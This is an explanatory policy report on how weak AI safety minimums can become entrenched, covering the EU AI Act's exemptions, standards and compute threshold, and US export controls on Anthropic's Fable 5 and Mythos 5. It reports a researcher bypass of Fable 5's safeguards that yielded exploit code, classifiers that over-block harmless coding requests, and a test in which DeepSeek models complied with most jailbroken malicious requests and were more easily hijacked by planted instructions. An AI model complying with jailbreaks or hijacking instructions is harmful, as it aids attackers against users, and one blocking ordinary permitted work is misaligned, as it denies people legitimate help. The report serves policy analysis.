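A law that sets one safety minimum for every company can also keep a low minimum in place for years. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, could entrench low minimums in three ways. High-risk systems already on the market, such as hiring software, are largely exempt from its main duties until their design changes significantly. The technical standards that explain those duties are late, and the first editions may be hard to replace. The strictest duties for general-purpose models depend on a fixed threshold of training computation, which becomes a worse measure of a model's abilities as training methods improve.

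### One hiring tool, date by date

A system is high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Its provider, usually the company that sells it, has to manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. These duties were to start applying to hiring tools on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them in July 2026.

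Suppose a company first sells a program called Shortlist in March 2027. Shortlist scores job applications for private employers, and the company never changes its design.

| Date | What takes effect | Effect on Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, for old and new systems alike | None, unless it does something banned, such as inferring emotions at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but no longer the high-risk duties | None. Under the original date, Shortlist would have had to meet those duties at launch |
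| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed purposes, including hiring | Exempt, because it was already on sale |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None, because it is a stand-alone program |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Still exempt, but a version meant for city governments would have to comply |

The exemption comes from Article 111 of the Act and covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. According to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can keep selling others without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The company could therefore still sell new copies of an unchanged Shortlist in 2035 under the exemption. A competitor whose similar program first goes on sale on 3 December 2027 has to meet every duty, although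 the program would have been exempt if one copy had been lawfully sold a week earlier.

By delaying the rules, the Omnibus also exempts more systems from them. Article 111 originally exempted systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Hiring tools that companies launch in the following 16 months now qualify too, and they can stay exempt long after the delay ends.

The exemption also gives the company a reason to leave faults alone. Suppose it discovers that Shortlist marks down people with career breaks, and that a redesign to fix this would bring in €50,000 of extra sales. If the redesign counts as a significant change, the company must also spend, say, €200,000 on meeting the high-risk duties, so it loses €150,000 by fixing the fault. Without the exemption it would have to spend the €200,000 anyway, and the fix would be worth making. The harm falls on the rejected applicants, who are not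 the company's customers.

Three things limit the damage. EU laws on discrimination and data protection apply to a hiring tool however old it is. The Omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. A new product can't qualify for the exemption by resembling an old one, whereas a new medical device can gain clearance that way through the 510(k) route.

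Software also changes more often than most products. If Shortlist relies on another developer's language model, the company may have to replace that model when its developer withdraws it. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat a significant change as much the same as a "substantial modification". That is roughly a change that the provider had not planned for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A new language model might well qualify. Retraining on last year's applications is harder to classify, and a company that wants to keep its exemption will prefer to call it routine.

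Employers bought existing systems lawfully and may depend on them, which is a fair reason to protect those systems. But the EU's exemptions for other old systems have end dates. Providers whose systems generated images or text before 2 August 2026 got four months to start marking the output as artificial. Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Only the exemption for high-risk systems outside the public sector has no end date, and Parliament and the Council could add one.

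The duties have not started, so no company has yet had to choose between fixing a hiring tool and keeping it exempt. The Act's text clearly creates an incentive not to fix the tool, but the size of that incentive will depend on what compliance costs and how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

### How a standard gets its legal force

The Act describes many duties in general terms. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, for example, but the Act does not specify how many good applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details:

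1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies and other interested groups comment on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

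After that, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. In its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission explained that this covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. If Shortlist's maker followed a standard on logging, an authority would have to assume that Shortlist's logs were adequate unless it could show otherwise, but it could still question the training data. Standards are voluntary, but a company that chooses another way to comply has to demonstrate its compliance without the presumption.

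CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI Act's standards, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025.

The first deadline was probably unrealistic. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, and the Commission had allowed less than two. A newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation, ETUC (2024), reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of Europe's particular circumstances. Separate standards may fit the Act better, but writing them probably did not save time.

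To speed up the development of standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the formal vote on a draft that does well in the enquiry and leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. Still, it allows them to publish a first edition before dealing with objections that experts have already raised.

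CEN and CENELEC adopted one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that providers who follow it will be presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, showed standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development.

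EN 18286 covers how a company organizes its work, for instance how it documents a system and controls changes to it. A company could follow the standard carefully and still sell a hiring tool that picks the wrong people. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore oversells it when it claims, "This standard changes everything".

The late standards also widened the exemption for old systems. The Omnibus lists them as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, alongside late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. JTC 21's missed deadlines therefore helped exempt hiring tools released during 16 more months, though it did not intend this. The new dates will not move automatically if the remaining standards are late again. Parliament and the Council would have to vote for another delay.

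### Is an early standard better than none?

Researchers are still working out how to test AI systems, so a standard written now may require a method that experts abandon in a few years. By then, companies will have built their procedures around that method, and auditors will have learned to check for it. A company that switches to a better test gives up the presumption of conformity for that requirement and has to persuade the authorities that it complies. As with QWERTY, people's investment in the old method would make the better one less attractive.

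JTC 21 can revise a standard, but revisions are slow too. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that it expects to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, The Brussels Times reported. Even at four years, a method that was reasonable in 2026 could still give companies legal protection in 2030 if researchers had already shown how to get around it.

The case for having a standard anyway is that companies must meet the Act's duties with or without one. Without a standard, each provider decides for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and has a reason to choose the cheapest answer it can defend. National authorities may also disagree with one another. A large company can pay lawyers to defend its interpretation, but a small one may be unable to afford them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents harmonised standards as a source of legal certainty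 for AI providers.

However, a standard may still let companies set their own minimum. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to adopt objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, DIN. Suppose one company accepts a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 2 in 100 qualified applicants, and another accepts one that wrongly rejects 15 in 100. Both could comply with this standard if each set its limit objectively and kept to it.

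The drafters had good reason to avoid a numerical limit, since a single one could hardly suit hiring software, border control and surgical robots. A standard about procedures also goes out of date more slowly than one that names a particular test, but it protects people less. A standard that stays current for years because it demands little, and that companies can cite as proof of safety, may therefore be more dangerous than one that goes out of date.

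The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if a standard is late or inadequate. Its October proposal would clarify when it may do so, make standards developed under EU law free to read, and require standards bodies to involve small companies, academics and civil society. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

Outsiders can notice a weak requirement before it has legal force only if they can see how the standards are developed. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

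### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply however customers use the models. All developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

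The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A common estimate of the total is 6 times the number of weights used for each token (a short piece of text) times the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 9 × 10^24 and fall just below.

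A fixed computing threshold has advantages. Developers plan their computing long before training ends, so they know early whether they will cross it, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will. They also have less room to dispute the result than they would with a test of dangerous capabilities.

Computation only roughly indicates what a model can do. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^24 in three years. It would be just as capable and dangerous, but it would fall below the threshold.

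The Chinese developer DeepSeek has already trained a capable model using less computation than the threshold. It reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little extra training. It reported that R1's results in mathematics and programming were close to those of OpenAI's o1, which was among the strongest models at the time. These results do not prove that R1 posed a systemic risk.

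The threshold also doesn't count computation used after training. A model can do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. Small models can also learn from the output of larger ones. The Act's recitals count the computation used to generate such training data, but do not mention the computation used to train the larger model. A specialized model, such as one that designs proteins, might be dangerous without being general-purpose.

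The Commission can correct for this in two ways. It can move a model that falls below the threshold into the stricter group, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This power lasts until August 2029, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

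So the threshold need not become entrenched, and changing it is much easier than amending the Act. But the pressure on the Commission is uneven, because companies just above the threshold know that raising it would save them money and can ask for that, while the people whom a lower threshold would protect do not know who they are.

### Models that never leave the company

The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, as the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer that uses a model only for its own work has not placed it on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release. Its recitals suggest that it does cover internal use that is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights, but much of what a developer might do with a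 new model, such as writing code or running experiments, meets neither condition.

A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for a year before the main safety duties applied to it. Protection during that time depends largely on the company's own frontier safety framework. Outsiders can still be harmed, as Hugging Face was in July 2026.

Extending the rules to every experiment would be excessive, because developers train many models they soon discard. A narrower rule could cover internal use of models above the training threshold. The notification duty already gives the Commission some early warning of such models, but only if the developer intends to release them in the EU.

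### The code of practice

The Commission has not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

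Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies, but not the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would provide. The Omnibus confirms this and describes the code's legal effect as limited. European Parliament Research points out that the Commission nevertheless presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

Because of the code's limited legal effect, companies have less legal protection to lose if it changes, so they have less reason to defend an outdated version. But the safety and security chapter lets each signatory propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as prEN 18228 would for high-risk systems. Unlike a purely voluntary promise, the code lets a regulator examine companies' safety frameworks. How much this raises the minimum level of safety depends on whether the regulator rejects weak criteria.

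### Enforcement since August 2026

That regulator is the AI Office, part of the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

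The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned the safety and security of advanced models, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

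*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is asking about incidents soon after they happen, even though some began in internal tests.

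These are only questions, and they don't yet show how the office will treat a company whose answers are unsatisfactory. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, the Future Society and other groups urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computation a company used and what its evaluations found.

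Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". Her group had called for firm enforcement before the powers took effect. If she is right, companies will learn how much evidence the AI Office expects from its early decisions, and a low standard of proof could be hard to raise later. By December 2026, the office had been able to use its powers for only four months.

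## Export controls on AI chips and models

An export control is a law that bans supplying a technology to foreign countries or people, or requires a license to do so. Such controls weakened encryption in the 1990s. In June 2026 the US government placed an export control on two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both for more than two weeks. Fable 5 returned with stricter safeguards, which Anthropic partly relaxed in September. Other controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, but a developer with less computing power does not necessarily build less safe models. Export controls could weaken protection if people who lose access to US models switch to open-weight models that block fewer harmful requests.

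### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was released to the public with safety classifiers that blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

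Anthropic was cautious because it considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A classifier cannot always tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own code. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called these extra blocks a "safety margin".

Suppose users send 10,000 requests about software in a day, 100 of them from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 1 per cent of the other 9,900, or 99. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 5 per cent of the others, or 495. The wider margin stops nine more harmful requests but also turns away 396 more harmless ones.

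### The letter of 12 June

A week before the release, the White House had issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to show the government new models first. Then researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

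On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

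Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license for an export that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation was an odd basis for a worldwide ban, because people with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant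 who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets, also lost access.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. If someone at a US company gives controlled source code to a foreign colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, because the colleague now has the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export. In 2026, Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that lawmakers designed export powers for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time.

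Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might argue that access could eventually transfer the technology: a foreign company could send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the legal question may remain open.

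### What the government feared

Officials explained the order only after issuing it. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that one senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's findings had convinced officials that users would soon be able to unlock the model's dangerous abilities.

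In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

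Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed no unusual capabilities. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

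Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this result. CyberScoop nevertheless wrote that, by all accounts, the abilities described in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, Anthropic about what this bypass had produced and officials about what the next one might produce. Even when a bypass does no harm, the developer still needs to know how it happened. Anthropic's best answer was that this one had unlocked only low-risk work, which the company had deliberately blocked as a safety margin. It also argued that no developer can currently make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop almost every new release.

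### How the models came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let listed organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove said that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. Fable 5 remained under the order.

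Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

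Anthropic also trained a new safety classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier did so in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It did not say how many more. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

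The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how well the safeguards resist others. Once a company has examples of a method, it can fairly easily train a classifier to recognize it. Methods that nobody has reported are harder to block, which is why Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit new ones.

### Anthropic relaxes the safeguards

Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards twice. The first change, on 7 August, was to the separate biology classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the change would cut the number of biology-related requests passed to a less capable model by about 85 per cent.

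The cybersecurity change came on 1 September with a new version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool can expect the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60 per cent less often per session than on Fable 5. One reason is that anyone may now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the same general kind of work that had alarmed officials in June. The safeguards still redirect requests to write exploits, carry out test break-ins or search compiled programs for flaws.

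The 60 per cent reduction in blocks is partly the result of a looser rule, because Anthropic now allows some requests that it previously wanted to block. It therefore does not mean that the classifiers became 60 per cent more accurate. Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the new safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity.

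Customers had complained about the blocks. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes users' requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. Such complaints created commercial pressure to weaken a safeguard, but weakening it was not necessarily a mistake. The people Fable 5 blocked included programmers trying to fix their own software, who could have used a weaker model for the same task.

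The strict setting of July lasted two months. It did not become entrenched, and neither did the weaker one it replaced.

### When a bypass counts as serious

Anthropic and several partners are drafting a common scale for bypasses, so that companies and governments can agree on when to act. In its draft, Anthropic rates a bypass from 0 to 4 according to four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
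2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily can an attacker find out about it?

A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0 overall, whatever the other answers are. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model reveal the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious. The same bypass would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests were right, the technique in Amazon's report would also score 0.

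This is a sensible way to decide which reports are urgent, but the score depends on how well other developers protect their models. Suppose only Fable can find a certain kind of flaw this year, so a bypass that unlocks this ability scores 3. If a rival publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards next year, the same bypass will score 0, and Anthropic will have less reason to fix it. Google DeepMind's policy of measuring the marginal risk of a release has the same weakness.

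### Why the result differed from the 1990s

In the 1990s, companies met US export rules by shortening the encryption keys in their products. The 2026 order named two models and did not exempt weaker versions of either. Anthropic persuaded the government that its safeguards were good enough, partly by making them stricter.

The government's aims also differed. Strong encryption had kept it from reading foreign messages. In 2026, however, it feared that people might misuse the model, and stronger safeguards reduced that risk.

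Customers never had their own copies of Fable 5, so Anthropic could also change the model for every user at once. The export ciphers behind FREAK and Logjam, by contrast, had stayed on thousands of separately run servers.

Still, the order weakened protection for some people. Axios reported that allies lost cyber capabilities when the models became unavailable. On 1 September, Mythos 5.1, the new version with fewer restrictions, was available only to certain US organizations, though Anthropic was working with the government to add foreign partners. A Canadian hospital that wants to check compiled software for flaws may therefore have to use a less capable tool than an approved American company can. A US export decision also left foreign customers with less protection in the 1990s.

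The order could also discourage companies from inviting outsiders to test their safeguards, since one critical report can now take a product off the market. Anthropic instead opened a reporting program, but it already had a public commitment to safety to defend, and a less committed company might prefer not to learn about flaws in its safeguards.

### The power remains

Lifting the order did not settle when the government may issue another. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that on 26 June Lutnick had reserved the right to change the license requirements again. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Some members of Congress objected to the use of private letters to make important policy, and Anthropic wants a legal process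 with clear technical criteria.

A law-firm article in National Law Review argues that the US imposes restrictions on AI quickly, but that they are reversed slowly or through lawsuits. Its examples only partly support this, since the Commerce Department lifted the June order after 18 days and reversed a 2025 restriction on Nvidia chips after about three months, both without being forced to by a court.

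The article's example of an old rule is more convincing. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as gone. But Commerce never formally removed the text. Like the export ciphers that nobody deleted after 2000, the rule was still there in July 2026, in the federal regulations, and officials could start enforcing it again without writing a new one. Commerce planned to replace it in the fiscal year ending that September.

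### Chips made to fit the rules

Export controls on chips have produced weaker versions of products, much as the encryption rules did. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its leading H100 but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

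A year later the government closed this gap by dropping the test for connection speed. The new rules multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion and scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which restrictions began for a chip of its design.

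The score leaves out memory. When a chip runs a model to write an answer, it often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them. The H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than the H100, so it is better at running models than its score suggests. Like the EU's threshold for training computation, the rule measures only part of what matters, and Nvidia could make memory faster without raising the score.

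US policy has since changed several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell even the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The department reversed course that July. In January 2026 it began considering exports of the much faster H200 case by case. Buyers must meet conditions, and cloud companies must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips.

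Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, criticized the contrast between the bureau's decision to stop Fable 5 and its permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China, CyberScoop reported. The two policies do look inconsistent if the aim is to keep dangerous AI abilities out of foreign hands. Advanced chips can help a foreign developer create a model with those abilities and run it without US safeguards, whereas Anthropic can monitor a foreign customer and cut off access.

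### Less computing power is not less safety

A shorter key always makes encryption weaker, but a slower chip does not make a model less safe in the same direct way. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s could do all the training computation for DeepSeek V3 in about 10 days, and 10,000 H20s could do it in about 65 days. The developer could train the same model on either chip, then add good safeguards or none.

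Slower chips may improve safety by delaying dangerous abilities. If a Chinese developer needs an extra year to match a US model, software companies have a year to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the Chinese model to look for them. This is one of the better arguments for chip controls, but it holds only if the companies use that year to fix the flaws.

A shortage of chips could also reduce safety, because testing and monitoring use the same chips as everything else. A company that uses 1,000 chips to answer customers would need another 200 to add monitoring with the same 20 per cent overhead as OpenAI's. If it could not buy them, it would have to serve about a sixth fewer customers or go without monitoring. A developer without enough chips to serve its users also has a reason to publish its weights and let others run the model.

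These incentives are plausible, but they are not evidence of how developers behave. A developer with plenty of chips may still use nearly all of them to make its next model more capable. A good test would compare how much safety testing the same developers did before and after their chip supply changed. Comparing Chinese models with US ones cannot isolate the effect of chip supply, because the developers also differ in funding, national laws, business models and how they release their models.

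### Switching to open-weight models

Export controls might also push foreign users towards models that the US government cannot switch off. At the G7 summit in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies as well as the economies relying on them. Users can download open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen and run them on their own computers, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

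This route weakens protection only if the open-weight models are good enough to replace US ones, they have weaker safeguards, and people switch to them because of the controls.

Chinese models can substitute for the leading models on many tasks. National Law Review reports that in May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July CAISI judged another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier. Someone who wants help writing ordinary software may hardly notice a six-month gap, but someone searching for unknown flaws might.

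CAISI also found evidence of weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models. In a September 2025 evaluation using a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models tested. AI agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. This affects honest users too, since an attacker could use a company's own assistant against it.

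The sponsor has an interest in these findings. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls and promotes American technology, and Lutnick presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But independent researchers can download the same DeepSeek model and check the results. A more practical limitation is that the evaluation covered models from 2025, and newer Chinese ones may behave differently. Companies that host an open-weight model can also add their own classifiers, which a test of the model alone would not cover.

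Even a small amount of switching could matter if the gap is still that large. Suppose attackers send 1,000 malicious requests to US models, which answer 80 of them. If the attackers move 100 of the requests to an open-weight model that answers 94 per cent, they get 94 answers from it and 72 from the US models, or 166 in total. Harm might not rise in proportion, because a weaker model's answers may be less useful. Attackers could also have chosen the open-weight model without any export controls.

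It is hardest to establish whether controls cause people to switch. Chinese models are certainly popular. National Law Review says they handled about 61 per cent of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads and were the basis of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. CAISI's 2025 evaluation reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since that January.

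None of these figures measures a reaction to the June order. Most of this growth came before the order, and the models are also cheap and easy to adapt. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, since a bank that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in its figures. Download counts can exceed the number of users, because one person can download a model many times and automated systems may do so every day. People who lost Fable 5 in June could still use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so many probably switched to another US model.

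A better test would compare businesses outside the United States with similar American ones, from before 12 June until several months after access returned. If the foreign businesses switched to open-weight models during the suspension and kept using them, while the American ones went back to Fable 5, fear of another order would be a likely reason.

Such a change could last much longer than the order did. A company that builds its products on Qwen has to adapt its software, train its staff and perhaps buy its own computers, so switching back is expensive. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION, both intended to give their countries more independence in AI, are also built on Qwen. If a base model has weak safeguards, the models built on it may have them too unless their developers add better ones. The June order strengthened the safeguards on one American model, but if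 it also led foreign developers to build on less protected models, weaker safeguards could become the default in products that Anthropic and the US government do not control.

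## Whether AI is more or less prone to lock-in than older technologies

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change it for every user at once, so weak safeguards should be easier to replace than old ciphers or an aircraft's warning system. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded its trained parameters. A company's working habits can also outlast all its models. AI developers resemble older industries in this respect, though there is little direct evidence so far that their habits have got worse.

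| What carries the weak default | Who can change it | What may keep it weak |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Its developer, for all users | Competition, customers' complaints, products built around its behavior |
| An open-weight model | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody can reach all the copies, and some users prefer the weakness |
| A company's habits | Its managers, or a regulator | Nothing has gone badly wrong yet |

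### Hosted models

Hosted models are retired quickly. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it 16 months later, in October 2025. Its policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Every customer then has to switch to another model, including those who would never have updated on their own. Website operators had no such deadline for dropping the export ciphers, which is partly why the ciphers lasted so long.

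Customers can still slow a change down. A bank may have spent months checking that a model reads its loan forms correctly, and a stricter safeguard could interrupt that work. But the bank can delay the change only until the provider retires the model.

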